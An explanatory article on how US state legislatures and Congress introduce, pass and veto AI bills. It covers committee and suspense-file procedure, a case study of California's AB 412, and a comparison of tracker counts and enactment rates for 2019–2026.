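# How often US legislatures introduce, pass and veto AI bills

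## How does an AI bill become law, and where can it die?

The US Congress and the fifty state legislatures can all make law on artificial intelligence (AI), and their members have introduced a fast-growing number of bills on the subject since about 2019. Most of those bills never become law. The national totals come from trackers, organisations that collect and classify bills. Each tracker decides for itself what counts as an AI bill, so its totals depend on its definition. MultiState, a firm that follows state bills for paying clients, uses a broad definition on its page *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. It includes bills that only set up a task force, as well as bills on funding for AI education, self-driving cars and facial recognition. By that definition, state lawmakers introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025, and 145 became law.

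AI bills go through the same procedure as bills on roads or schools, and bills rarely die by losing a vote. CalMatters (2025), a Californian news organisation, looked at the 2,403 bills that died in California's 2023–24 session and found that a majority of lawmakers had voted "no" on just 25 of them, about 1%. That figure covers bills on every subject, and California may not be typical, but MultiState describes a similar pattern across the states, where most bills "gradually peter out".

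### One bill's path

California's Assembly Bill 412 illustrates this process. The bill, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required developers of generative AI to document the copyrighted material they train on. It would also have given copyright holders a way to find out whether their work was used, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). The dates and votes below come from LegiScan's *CA AB412*, a public log of every action on the bill.

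A bill begins when a member introduces it. The chamber's leaders then refer it to one or more policy committees. This is the first stage where it can die, because in most legislatures the committee chair decides which bills get a hearing. A bill without a hearing gets no vote and dies when a deadline passes. Leaders can also refer a bill to three committees when one would be enough, which gives three chairs the chance to block it by not hearing it.

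Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 412 in February 2025. It cleared the Assembly's privacy committee 10–3 and its judiciary committee 9–1, and went through six rounds of amendments before it reached the floor. On 12 May the full Assembly passed it 45–16, with LegiScan listing another 18 members as absent. A California bill needs a majority of the whole membership, which is 41 of 80 votes in the Assembly, so an absence hurts a bill as much as a vote against it. Floor leaders can also stop a bill by never calling the vote.

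The second chamber then repeats the whole process. In July 2025 the Senate cancelled AB 412's first hearing at the author's request. The following spring it re-referred the bill, this time to three committees. The first two approved it in June 2026, by votes of 6–2 and 12–0. The bill still needed approval from the Appropriations Committee, which reviews bills for their cost.

### The suspense file

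Most legislatures have a fiscal committee. California has one in each chamber, and both use a holding list called the suspense file. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Rules of Procedure* require the committee to put a bill on the file if, in any one year, it would cost the state's General Fund or private funds $50,000 or more, or special funds $150,000 or more, regardless of offsetting revenue. The California Assembly Appropriations Committee's rules generally set the threshold at $150,000 for any fund. These sums are small for a state that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so many bills that few people would think of as spending bills end up on the file.

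The transfer takes almost no time. CalMatters watched the Assembly committee move 82 bills onto its file in under two minutes. Twice a year, in May and August, each committee then announces its decisions on the whole list in a single hearing. In summer 2024, the two committees killed about a third of 830 bills.

On 3 August 2026, the California Senate Appropriations Committee voted 7–0 to place AB 412 on its suspense file, a step LegiScan's log tags as a "pass". Ten days later the committee held the bill, along with roughly 150 of the 560 or so measures in its *Senate Appropriations Committee Suspense File Hearing* (2026). The committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2026) gives vote counts for bills that moved on, but lists AB 412 only as "Held in Committee and under submission". According to California Globe, a state politics site, there is no count because the committee announces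 only the bills that will get a vote and takes no action on the rest. *Outcomes of the Appropriations Suspense Hearings*, an update from CSAC, the association of California's counties, describes a bill held at the last suspense hearing of a session as "effectively dead".

It's hard to say whether cost was the real reason AB 412 died. Seven weeks earlier, the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill listed "Fiscal: No". Lorena Gonzalez, a former chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, told CalMatters that chairs of policy committees used to bring her lists of bills they wanted dead but had failed to kill. So the fiscal committee sometimes kills bills on behalf of other committees. Gonzalez also rejected the charge of secrecy, saying that anyone can read the cost estimates and weigh in. Assemblymember Corey Jackson, who lost a child tax credit bill this way, answered that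 in many cases "you don't know" who killed a bill. Some Democrats accused the governor's administration of inflating cost estimates to stop health bills it disliked, which the administration denied. If they were right, a governor can defeat a bill without vetoing it, and veto counts don't include such defeats.

Trackers' labels for such bills can mislead. LegiScan still lists AB 412 as "Engrossed", meaning that it passed its first chamber, with "50% progression". In late November 2026, three months after lawmakers had gone home, CalMatters' *AB 412* page still listed it as "In Progress". Researchers sometimes err in the other direction. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) sorts 43 legislative documents on labelling AI-generated content into seven enacted laws and 36 "rejected bills", but if those bills fared anything like California's, hardly any of the 36 were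 voted down.

### When the two chambers disagree

If AB 412 had left the committee and passed the Senate, it would still have needed one more step before reaching the governor, because both chambers must approve the same text and the Senate had amended the bill three times. The first chamber can agree to the second chamber's changes. If it refuses, the bill usually goes to a conference committee, a small group from both chambers that negotiates a single version. *Making Laws* (2002), from the Minnesota House Research Department, charts a procedure in which each house must adopt the conference report without amendments and then pass the bill again. Here too, a bill with majority support can die, because the negotiators may not finish before the session ends.

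### Sessions, deadlines and second chances

Many sessions are short. New Mexico's in 2026 lasted 30 days. Virginia's opened on 14 January, closed to new bills on 23 January and ended on 14 March, according to MultiState. Its crossover deadline, the date by which a bill must pass its first chamber to be considered in the second, was 17 February. A bill could die without any discussion if its committee was busy for the five weeks before that deadline.

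Deadlines mostly kill bills that lack powerful supporters, because legislative leaders can often get around the deadlines for bills they want to keep alive. According to MultiState, Iowa legislators send an expired bill to a tax or spending committee that the deadlines don't cover, and Washington legislators certify a bill as necessary to implement the budget.

Forty-six state legislatures now meet every year. The other four, in Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas, hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. The *2026 Legislative Session Calendar* (2026), from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), lists no regular session for any of them in 2026. A search for a single even year on the tracker BillTrack50 returns no bills from these states. National totals therefore exclude Texas every second year, so comparing 2026 with 2024 is safer than comparing it with 2025.

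Some annual legislatures also limit their agenda every other year. NCSL's *Legislative Sessions*, a guide from about 2004, lists six, including Wyoming and New Mexico, where even-year sessions are mainly for the budget. Governors can call special sessions between regular sessions, but only for stated purposes. North Dakota held a three-day special session on rural health in January 2026.

In some states, bills left unfinished at the end of the first year of a two-year session can carry over into the second. MultiState's session table marks 25 states where 2025 bills could carry over into 2026, though its AI page gives the number as 23. *The Return of Carryover Bills* (Micheli, 2022) explains that California keeps a first-year bill only if it has passed its first chamber by 31 January of the second year. AB 412 did so eight months before the deadline. In Maine, a committee may hold over only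 specific bills, and only with the presiding officers' permission, according to the Maine Legislature. In states without carryover, a sponsor who wants to keep trying has to introduce the same text again as a new bill. No state lets a bill carry over indefinitely, and AB 412 could not continue into 2027.

Sponsors also improve their odds within a single year by using companion bills, which are identical or nearly identical bills that members introduce in both chambers at once. Each chamber can then start work without waiting for the other. Normally at most one of the pair becomes law, and when one does, the other dies because it is no longer needed.

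### What the governor can do

Once both chambers have approved the same text, the bill has *passed*. It has not yet been *enacted*, and the gap between those two words is the governor's territory. (Nebraska has a single chamber, so one approval is enough there.)

The governor can sign the bill. If the governor does nothing, the bill becomes law without a signature in most states. In eleven states, by MultiState's count, doing nothing after the legislature has adjourned kills the bill, which is called a pocket veto. Minnesota has both rules. The Minnesota House Research Department's *Veto Procedures* (2018) explains that an unsigned bill becomes law during the session, but dies if it reaches the governor in the last three days of the two-year session or later.

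A full veto sends the whole bill back with the governor's objections. Utah Policy's *Governors veto power across the country* reports that governors in 44 states can also strike out single items, usually spending, and that seven states have an amendatory veto, which lets the governor return a bill with specific changes attached. In Illinois, according to The Caucus Blog (2015), lawmakers can accept those changes by a majority of the members elected to each chamber, or by three-fifths if the law is to take effect before the following June. They can also insist on their original text by a three-fifths vote, but the bill dies if they do neither.

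A legislature can override a full veto, and the bill then becomes law. The required vote is two-thirds in 37 states, three-fifths in seven and a simple majority in six, according to MultiState. Some states count a share of all elected members, while others count only members present, according to NCSL's *Inside the Legislative Process*. In a 100-seat chamber with 90 members present, two-thirds is 67 votes under the first rule and 60 under the second. The timing of a veto can also prevent an override. In Idaho, a veto after adjournment is final, whereas Louisiana and Virginia schedule a session to deal with late vetoes.

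### How Congress differs

A bill in Congress passes through the same basic stages, but on a looser calendar. Each Congress lasts two years, and unfinished bills carry over from the first year to the second, then die when that Congress ends. There is no general crossover deadline. Ending debate on most bills in the Senate takes 60 of 100 votes, an obstacle that most state chambers lack. If the president neither signs nor returns a bill within ten days, it normally becomes law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Regular Vetoes and Pocket Vetoes* (2019) explains. But if Congress has adjourned and the president cannot return the bill, the unsigned bill dies, which is called a pocket veto. Overriding a regular veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The president has no item or amendatory veto.

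### Two rates, and how to distort them

Two fractions summarise how bills fare:

**Enactment rate** = bills enacted ÷ bills introduced

**Veto rate** = bills vetoed ÷ bills presented to the governor

Suppose members of a state legislature introduce 100 AI bills in 2025. Fifteen pass both chambers and go to the governor, who vetoes three. The other 12 become law. The enactment rate is 12 ÷ 100, or 12%, and the veto rate is 3 ÷ 15, or 20%. If the legislature overrides one of the vetoes, the enactment rate rises to 13%, but the veto rate stays at 20% because the governor still vetoed three bills.

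Dividing vetoes by introductions understates how often governors veto the bills that reach them. The same three vetoes are only 3% of the 100 introductions. MultiState's published national "veto rate" of 0.4% for the 2025–26 sessions, which covers bills of every kind, is also a share of introductions. Governors vetoed 4.4% of the bills that reached them.

Companion bills, which put the same proposal before both chambers, lower the enactment rate. Suppose legislators in a state introduce 100 AI bills and 12 become law. If 40 of those bills are 20 companion pairs, there are only 80 separate proposals. If the 12 laws are all different, a tracker that counts bills would report a rate of 12%, while one that counts proposals would report 15%.

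Carryover distorts the figures more than an override does. Suppose there is no override, and the 85 of the original 100 bills that never passed carry over into 2026. Members introduce 65 new bills that year, and 15 bills become law, some carried over and some new.

| What the tracker counts | Calculation | Enactment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 alone | 12 ÷ 100 | 12% |
| 2026, new bills only | 15 ÷ 65 | 23% |
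| 2026, new and carried-over bills | 15 ÷ 150 | 10% |
| Both years, each bill once | 27 ÷ 165 | 16% |

The 23% figure is the least reliable of these because its numerator includes some laws whose bills are missing from its denominator. Counting each bill once over the full session avoids this problem but means waiting two years for the result.

One way lawmakers can revive a stalled proposal, according to MultiState, is to fold it into another bill by amendment or substitution. The original bill is still recorded as dead even if all of its text has become law, and no choice of denominator corrects for this.

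## How many AI bills are introduced and enacted, and is the rate low?

State legislators introduced about 1,200 AI bills in 2025, and about 150 became law. Most trackers roughly agree on the number of laws but disagree much more about the number of bills, which is partly why enactment rates for that year range from about 9% to about 21%. MultiState's broad count gives a rate of 12%, and state bills on all subjects don't seem to become law at a higher rate.

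### The yearly totals

MultiState's yearly figures start in 2023, when it found fewer than 200 AI bills in state legislatures. It found 635 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025. NCSL's count of bills aimed at the private sector, a narrower group, grew similarly. It rose from 86 in 2023 to 589 in 2025, according to *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

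The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counts fewer than 10 state AI laws in 2020 and 150 in 2025. The previous year's edition gave 131 for 2024. New York University's Center on Technology Policy found 159 for 2025, according to its director, Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*.

| Year | MultiState: introduced | MultiState: enacted | NCSL: introduced | Stanford HAI: enacted | Brennen (NYU): enacted |
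|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | – | – | – | under 10 in 2020 | – |
| 2023 | under 200 | – | – | – | – |
| 2024 | 635 | 99 | – | 131 | – |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | over 1,200 | 150 | 159 |
| 2026 | – | – | over 800 by 20 March | – | 109 by 1 July |

NCSL's 2025 total comes from a briefing one of its policy associates gave an Arizona House committee, summarised in Citizen Portal's *NCSL policy associate briefs Arizona committee on surge of state AI laws*. The total covers the 50 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026), a post by the Free State Foundation, a think tank, gives "over 1,000" for the states and the District alone. The two territories are unlikely to have produced 200 AI bills, so the lower figure is probably rounded more loosely.

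There is little data on the years before 2023. Virginia Commonwealth University counted 888 AI bills from 2019 to 2024, and MultiState found at most about 835 in 2023 and 2024. If the two used similar definitions, that would leave more than 50 bills for 2019 to 2022. The definitions probably differ, so this supports only a rough estimate of dozens of bills a year, not hundreds.

All these totals count each law once, whatever it does. Connecticut's SB 5 of 2026 counts as one law, though it sets rules for developers of the most advanced AI models, creates a scheme for testing AI products under relaxed requirements, and adds rules on chatbots and youth safety. Colorado's SB 189, also from 2026, adds one to the total too, but it replaced a stricter AI law from 2024 before that law had taken effect. So a rising number of AI laws doesn't always mean more regulation.

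### The 2026 count so far

Legislators probably introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in any earlier year. A month into the year, JD Supra's *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026) put the number at 300, and the IAPP cited estimates of at least 240. By 20 March, NCSL's tracker listed more than 800 bills in 44 states and the District of Columbia. Around the middle of the year, *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup advocacy group Engine, reported a total of more than 1,500 bills in 45 states.

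That is about a quarter more than MultiState's total for 2025, even though Texas and three other states held no regular session in 2026. The real increase may be smaller, because Engine isn't a tracker and its count may include bills carried over from 2025. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, released a survey of the year on 1 December. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) reports that nearly every state with an active session introduced AI legislation, but gives no total. The claim fits Engine's 45 states, since only 46 legislatures had regular sessions.

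By 1 July 2026, Brennen counted 109 AI laws in 29 states, slightly fewer than the 121 in 39 states at the same point in 2025. The drop of 12 may not reflect federal pressure, because the Texas legislature has no regular session in 2026. Stanford HAI credits Texas with 12 AI laws in 2025, so the absence of Texas could account for most or all of the difference, although the two centres may not count the same Texas laws.

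The calendar also explains part of the fall in the number of states. Of the 21 states without a new AI law on 1 July, ten still had legislatures in session. The other eleven included the four states with no regular session that year. That leaves about seven states whose legislatures finished their sessions without enacting an AI law.

The final figure for 2026 will be well above 109. Of the 159 laws NYU counted for 2025, 38 came after 1 July, and another 38 would bring the 2026 total to 147. California decides most of its bills late in the year. According to MultiState's *Weekly Updates* (2026), California legislators considered 96 AI bills in 2026 and sent fewer than half to the governor, who signed several by the 30 September deadline. New York's governor had until the end of the year to act on the AI bills that the state's legislators passed in June.

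It is too early to calculate an enactment rate for 2026. Dividing NYU's 109 laws by Engine's 1,500 bills gives 7%, but the laws cover half a year, the bills cover nearly a full session, and the two counts come from different sources.

The legislative calendar will probably also raise the totals for 2027. Texas lawmakers had filed more than 30 AI bills by 20 November 2026 for the session that opens on 12 January 2027.

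### Why the rates for 2025 differ

The Future of Privacy Forum, a data-policy think tank, found the lowest rate for 2025 in *The State of State AI* (2025), with 20 successes out of 210 bills. The highest rate comes from the Consumer Federation of America, which cited a Vanderbilt University database with 219 enactments out of 1,065 bills. MultiState published an interim count in *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) and a full-year count in *2025 State of State AI Policy*.

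| Count for 2025 | Bills | Laws | Enactment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Privacy Forum, October | 210 | 20 | 9.5% |
| MultiState, 21 November | 1,136 | 136 | 12.0% |
| MultiState, full year | 1,208 | 144 | 11.9% |
| Vanderbilt database | 1,065 | 219 | 20.6% |

MultiState's figures have small inconsistencies. Its tracker page gives 145 laws for 2025, while its year-end review gives 144. For 2024, the tracker page gives 635 bills and the review gives 634. The November report gives the share of bills enacted as 10%, but 136 laws out of 1,136 bills is 12%. The year-end review counts 72 more bills introduced than the November report. Only seven legislatures were still in session on 21 November, so some of the 72 were probably older bills that MultiState found or reclassified late. Its 2025 list of laws also includes two Virginia bills that the governor signed in 2024, because Virginia's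 session ran across both years.

None of that changes the rate much, but the rules for which bills to include matter more. MultiState's broad list combines what hundreds of clients want to follow, so it includes "right to compute" bills, which protect access to computing power, and budget items that encourage AI investment in a state.

The Future of Privacy Forum looks for bills that could change how companies operate. It leaves out updates to criminal statutes, bills that mention AI only in passing, and bills on elections, housing, agriculture, workforce investment and public education. It includes a bill about government agencies if the bill would probably bind private suppliers.

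Those exclusions remove most of the year's laws. By MultiState's breakdown, 67 of its 144 laws dealt with deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), 27 contained no mandates, 22 bound only public bodies, and the remaining 28 placed mandates on private developers or on businesses that use AI. Only those 28 closely resemble the laws the Future of Privacy Forum was counting, and it found 20. Its count stopped in October, before the last laws of the year, and includes "enrolled" bills, which both chambers had approved but the governor might still veto.

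The two sources roughly agree about 2025. The narrow definition reduces MultiState's count of bills by 83% and its count of laws by 86%. Because both counts fall by about the same proportion, the enactment rates differ by only two and a half percentage points.

Law firms tend to limit their coverage in similar ways, since their clients are mostly companies. One set of weekly updates on LexBlog (2026) leaves out government use of AI, insurance, education, deepfakes and election interference, among other subjects. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* (2026) sorts enacted laws under three headings: laws affecting every sector, health care, and employment. A law against deepfakes of political candidates doesn't clearly fit under any of them.

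Stanford HAI counts a law if its enacted text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". This includes long acts that mention AI in a single clause, but misses laws on topics such as facial recognition or "synthetic media" that never use the phrase. In 2024 the rule seems to have added more laws than it missed. Stanford HAI's AI Index 2025 reported 131 laws out of 629 proposals for that year, or 21%, while MultiState reported 99 out of 635, or 16%. The numbers of proposals were nearly the same, so the difference in rates comes almost entirely from the number of laws counted. For 2025 the law counts were much closer, with 150 from Stanford HAI and 144 from MultiState.

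The Vanderbilt figure is harder to explain. The database has fewer bills than MultiState but 75 more laws, so a narrower choice of bills can't fully explain its higher rate. Its definition of success is probably broader. Legislatures enact laws but also adopt resolutions, which usually pass more easily because most have no legal force. NCSL's figures may mix the two, since Citizen Portal's summary refers to about 45 states that "adopted or enacted" AI measures in 2025.

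Laws on data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, could also account for some of the difference. Brennen lists 37 data centre laws for 2025 separately from the 159 AI laws. A tracker that combined them would report 196, close to 219. Either explanation could be wrong, but the other full-year counts of laws are 144, 150 and 159, so 21% looks more like an upper limit than a typical value.

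The number of AI bills counted can depend heavily on whether AI has to be a bill's main subject. CAID (2026), which runs a tracker of state AI legislation, lists 108 AI-related bills in Colorado from 2021 to early 2026, but AI is the primary subject of only 38. A tracker that includes all AI-related bills could therefore correctly list almost three times as many Colorado bills as one that includes only bills mainly about AI.

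Which type of AI bill is most common depends on how the bills are categorized. NCSL's largest category in 2025 was private-sector bills, with 589. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* reviewed more than 1,000 bills, and its most common theme was how governments use and manage AI, with 223. The Florida review treats consumer protection as a separate theme, so it presumably splits up much of what NCSL counts as private-sector bills.

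The bills and laws used to calculate an enactment rate should come from the same list. For example, dividing Stanford HAI's 150 laws by the Future of Privacy Forum's 210 bills would give a meaningless rate of 71%.

Counts of enacted laws match fairly well when they use broad rules for what qualifies as an AI law. Built In's *State AI Regulations* cites NCSL for more than 100 laws in 38 states in the first half of 2025, and NYU counts 121 in 39 states for the same months. Laws are easier to agree on than bills because there are far fewer of them and each has a final text and a date.

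### Which states enact the laws

The state totals in Stanford HAI's report add up to 416 AI laws from 2016 to 2025, more than a third of them from 2025. California has 62, or 15% of the total. Maryland (28), Virginia (25) and Utah (24) come next, and these four states account for a third of all the laws. The median state has five. Twenty-six states have five or fewer, and together they have 79, only 17 more than California. Missouri and Rhode Island have none.

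The pattern in 2025 was similar. California enacted 20 AI laws, Texas 12 and New York 10, together 28% of the 150 enacted that year.

Outside California, population doesn't explain much of this. Pennsylvania has four laws and Ohio three, while Utah, a much smaller state whose 2026 session closed on 6 March, has 24. North Dakota has 12, although its legislature holds regular sessions only every other year.

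The ranking also depends on what counts. MultiState lists 271 "major actions" on AI by the states, including regulations and executive orders as well as laws. California leads that list too, with 38, followed by Texas (16), Illinois (15), New York (15) and Utah (14). Maryland and Virginia drop out of the top five, presumably because many of their laws are small or mention AI without being mainly about it.

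AI laws are still widespread. Brennen found that 46 states enacted at least one in 2025, close to NCSL's figure of about 45. Most states now enact a few AI laws in an active year, and a handful enact ten or more.

The states also differ in the share of their AI bills that succeed. In Colorado, 13 of CAID's 38 core AI bills (34%) had become law by early 2026. Nine of the 38 dated from 2026, so some may still have been pending. In California, MultiState reports that "less than half" of 96 AI bills passed both chambers in 2026, which probably means the share was not far below half. Vetoes will have reduced the share that became law.

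Because the national rate is about 12%, states like these must be offset by others that pass very few of their AI bills. New York may be one of them. The University of Florida's review counted 30 bills on government use of AI in New York and 14 in California, but New York enacted half as many AI laws as California in 2025. This is weak evidence, because the bills cover one theme while the laws cover all of them, and because New York legislators often file the same proposal in both chambers, which inflates the state's bill count.

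### Is 12% low?

About one in eight AI bills from 2025 had become law by the end of the year. Whether that rate is low depends on how often other bills become law.

MultiState says that, on average, less than 15% of the bills state lawmakers introduce become law. It gives only this upper limit and doesn't say what period it covers. The average could be the share of all state bills that become law, which gives more weight to legislatures with more bills, or the mean of the 50 state rates, which weights every state equally.

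A second estimate comes from MultiState's two veto figures for bills of every kind in 2025–26: 0.4% of introductions and 4.4% of the bills that reached governors. Dividing the first by the second gives the share of bills that reached a governor:

**0.4% ÷ 4.4% ≈ 9%**

Because the 0.4% is rounded, the true share could be from about 8% to about 10%. Subtracting the vetoed bills leaves an enactment rate of just under 9%. If MultiState made its calculation while some 2026 sessions were still open, the final rate will be somewhat higher.

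By MultiState's counts, 15.6% of AI bills were enacted in 2024 and 11.9% in 2025. Both rates are above 9%, but only the 2024 rate is above the 15% ceiling. On these figures, AI bills are at least as likely to be enacted as ordinary ones, though the comparison is rough and several adjustments could change it.

MultiState counts New York's companion bills separately as introductions but merges them when it counts laws. If one in five AI bills nationally duplicates another, counting each proposal only once would raise the 2025 enactment rate from 12% to 15%.

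Non-AI bills have companions too, so the same correction would raise their rate from just under 9% to about 11%. Duplicates alone could raise their rate to that of AI bills only if more than a quarter of non-AI bills were duplicates and no AI bills were, which seems unlikely.

MultiState's rate for 2025 leaves out bills that carried over and became law in 2026. Every 12 such bills add one percentage point to the 2025 group's eventual rate. The ordinary rate of just under 9% covers two-year sessions, so it already includes many bills that passed late in this way. Counting carryover therefore raises the AI rate relative to the ordinary rate.

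Carryover also raises the 2024 rate, because some of that year's laws began as bills in 2023. This may explain part of the fall from 15.6% to 11.9%. The two years combined produced 243 laws from about 1,843 bills, or 13.2%, which is more reliable than either year's rate.

States without carryover have the opposite problem, because sponsors have to refile proposals that have not passed, and the totals can then include the same proposal several times. This inflates any count that spans many years, such as Virginia Commonwealth University's count of 888.

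The 12% rate is better than it looks if AI bills come disproportionately from legislatures that pass few bills of any kind, and worse if they come disproportionately from states that pass many, like Colorado. Evidence from New York weakly supports the first possibility. Settling the question would require each state's rates for AI bills and for all bills, taken from the same tracker.

Many ordinary bills, such as those that rename a bridge or correct an old statute, have no opponents, and they raise the general enactment rate. Bills on a contested subject may be enacted much less often. AI bills include popular measures as well as contested ones, and 67 of the 144 AI laws in 2025 dealt with deepfakes. The overall rate for AI bills could therefore be close to normal even if the rate for bills that would regulate companies is much lower.

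The Future of Privacy Forum's 9.5% is the best available check on that, and it is close to the ordinary rate. But it is based on so few bills that five more or five fewer successes would move it by more than two percentage points. A wider definition of a private-sector bill gives a lower rate. If the 28 laws with private-sector mandates on MultiState's list came from a pool the size of NCSL's 589 private-sector bills, about 5% succeeded. This mixes two trackers, and NCSL's category probably includes bills that would impose no mandate, so 5% is likely too low.

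Privacy or social media bills would be a better comparison for AI bills than bills on all subjects, because they often involve the same companies and committees. But that comparison would require a single tracker with the same rules for both subjects. Currently, there is little evidence that AI bills as a whole fail unusually often. The claim is more plausible for AI bills that would regulate companies, which have estimated enactment rates of about 5% to 10%, compared with just under 9% for state bills in general.

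## Why does Congress enact so few AI bills?

Congress enacts few bills on any subject, and AI bills seem to do about as well as others. Members of Congress introduced 221 AI bills in 2024 and enacted four, or 1.8%, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). The 118th Congress, which sat in 2023 and 2024, enacted 274 laws out of some 16,000 bills on all subjects, or just under 2%. The states' enactment rate for AI bills was 21% in the same report, but most of the gap between Congress and the states probably has little to do with AI.

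Congress's general rate of passing bills doesn't fully explain why it enacts so few AI bills. Congress has passed laws on AI research, on the government's own use of AI and on deepfakes, but by September 2026 it had passed no general rules for the companies that build AI models. Sponsors of such rules have repeatedly run into disputes over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law on the same matter.

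### The counts, Congress by Congress

No tracker offers one consistent series from 2019 to 2026. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) used Bloomberg Government data to count 173 pieces of legislation in the 116th Congress that focused on AI or contained language about it. Stanford HAI counted 171 bills in 2023 and 221 in 2024, for a total of 392 in the 118th. It also describes the 2024 figure as almost three times that of 2022, which implies about 80 bills in the second year of the 117th.

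| Congress | AI bills introduced | Some AI measures that became law |
|---|---|---|
| 116th (2019–2021) | 173 | National AI Initiative Act, AI in Government Act, IOGAN Act |
| 117th (2021–2023) | about 80 in 2022 alone | AI Training Act, Advancing American AI Act |
| 118th (2023–2025) | 392 | four laws in 2024 |
| 119th (2025–2027) | "dozens" by September 2026 | Take It Down Act, AI provisions in the 2026 defence authorisation |

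The figure of "dozens" comes from Bullis (2026), *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. It doesn't mean that members lost interest after 2024, because a reporter's count is probably much narrower than a tracker's. The figure is also too imprecise for calculating an enactment rate for the 119th Congress.

Most of the AI laws from the 116th and 117th Congresses concern research or the government itself. The IOGAN Act, for example, supports research on detecting deepfakes. The AI in Government Act created a centre to help federal agencies adopt AI, and the AI Training Act requires training for officials who buy AI systems.

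The number of federal AI laws depends on the counting method. Stanford HAI's 2025 edition gives 27 for 2016 to 2024. The 2026 edition covers one more year but gives 25, because Stanford HAI changed its method. By either count, Congress has enacted about three a year.

### Laws inside other laws

These totals exclude many AI provisions that became law inside larger bills. A must-pass bill is one that Congress can't easily let fail, usually because the government needs the money or legal authority it provides. The main example is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets policy for the armed forces and which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. A stand-alone bill needs its own floor time and usually 60 votes in the Senate, while a provision in the NDAA only has to stay in a bill that will probably pass.

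The National AI Initiative Act became law this way. Representative Eddie Bernice Johnson introduced it in March 2020 as H.R. 6216, which never got its own floor vote. Lawmakers put a version of it into the defence bill instead. The Act set up a White House office to coordinate federal AI research, authorised a network of research institutes, and required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. In December 2020 President Trump vetoed the defence bill for reasons unrelated to AI. Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021, two days before its term ended.

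Trackers count H.R. 6216 as a failed bill, as they do state bills that lawmakers fold into others, and they count the NDAA as one AI law at most. Stanford HAI warns in a footnote that its totals may be too low for this reason. Suppose members introduce 100 AI bills, two become law on their own and eight more become law as part of the NDAA. A tracker would report at most three laws (the two bills and the NDAA), a rate of about 3%, even though ten of the 100 proposals became law.

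Congress has continued to put AI provisions in larger bills. The NDAA for 2026 included provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A month later, the House passed a package of spending bills with explicit support for AI research and standards, according to Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Counting every such provision would raise the federal total, perhaps by a lot, but these examples suggest that much of the increase would be in research, funding and defence rather than rules for AI companies.

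### A bill that passed on its own

The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a report. Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, sponsored it in the Senate, which passed a first version in December 2024. That version died in the House when the 118th Congress ended.

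Cruz reintroduced the bill in January 2025. The Senate passed it in February without a recorded vote, the House passed it 409–2 in April, and Trump signed it on 19 May. The bill addressed a specific harm with identifiable victims, had sponsors in both parties, and left state AI laws in place. Few proposals to regulate AI developers have all three advantages.

Those advantages don't guarantee success, as a closely related bill shows. The Take It Down Act doesn't give victims a right to sue for damages, although Stanford HAI's summary says it does. A separate bill from Senator Richard Durbin would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue the people who make or share them. The Senate passed it in July 2024, but the House didn't. The Senate passed it again on 13 January 2026, and the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed that as the bill's latest step in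 August.

### Do committees explain the low rate?

Khan, Rushdi and Akengin looked for a procedural explanation in *From Proposals to Enactment*, a study for a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025. They collected 150 AI bills from 2017 to August 2025 from Congress.gov, the official database, and sorted them by outcome.

| Outcome | Bills |
|---|---|
| Stalled in committee | 89 |
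| No action after introduction | 26 |
| Expired without action | 14 |
| Reached a floor calendar but got no vote | 13 |
| Passed | 3 |
| Declined | 1 |

By this count, 59% of the bills stalled in committee and 2% passed. None of the three that passed dealt with AI safety. The paper concludes that Congress has many proposals on AI safety but rarely acts on them.

The categories add up to 146, which leaves four bills unexplained. They also overlap, because every bill that stalls in committee eventually expires. The 2025 bills still had more than a year left when data collection ended, so it was too early to call them failures.

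The sample is also small. Stanford HAI counted 392 AI bills in 2023 and 2024, more than twice the number in this study, which covers nearly nine years. A stricter definition of an AI bill could explain the difference, but the results would then apply only to bills that meet that definition.

The study's best-known number is an "action rate" of 4.23%, which it compares with 6.25% for bills on all subjects. The authors define the rate as follows:

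**Action rate = (bills passed + bills declined) ÷ bills proposed**

The paper's own figures give (3 + 1) ÷ 150, or 2.7%, and using the 146 bills in the table as the denominator gives the same result. With 150 bills or fewer, the only fractions that round to 4.23% are 3 out of 71 and 6 out of 142. The 4.23% figure may therefore come from an earlier version of the dataset or be an average of yearly rates.

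The correction makes AI bills look worse compared with other bills, but the comparison is based on very few cases. At a rate of 6.25%, about nine of the 150 bills would have reached an outcome, but only four did. The action rate also counts a bill that Congress votes down the same as one it passes, so the 2% figure is more useful for measuring how often AI bills become law.

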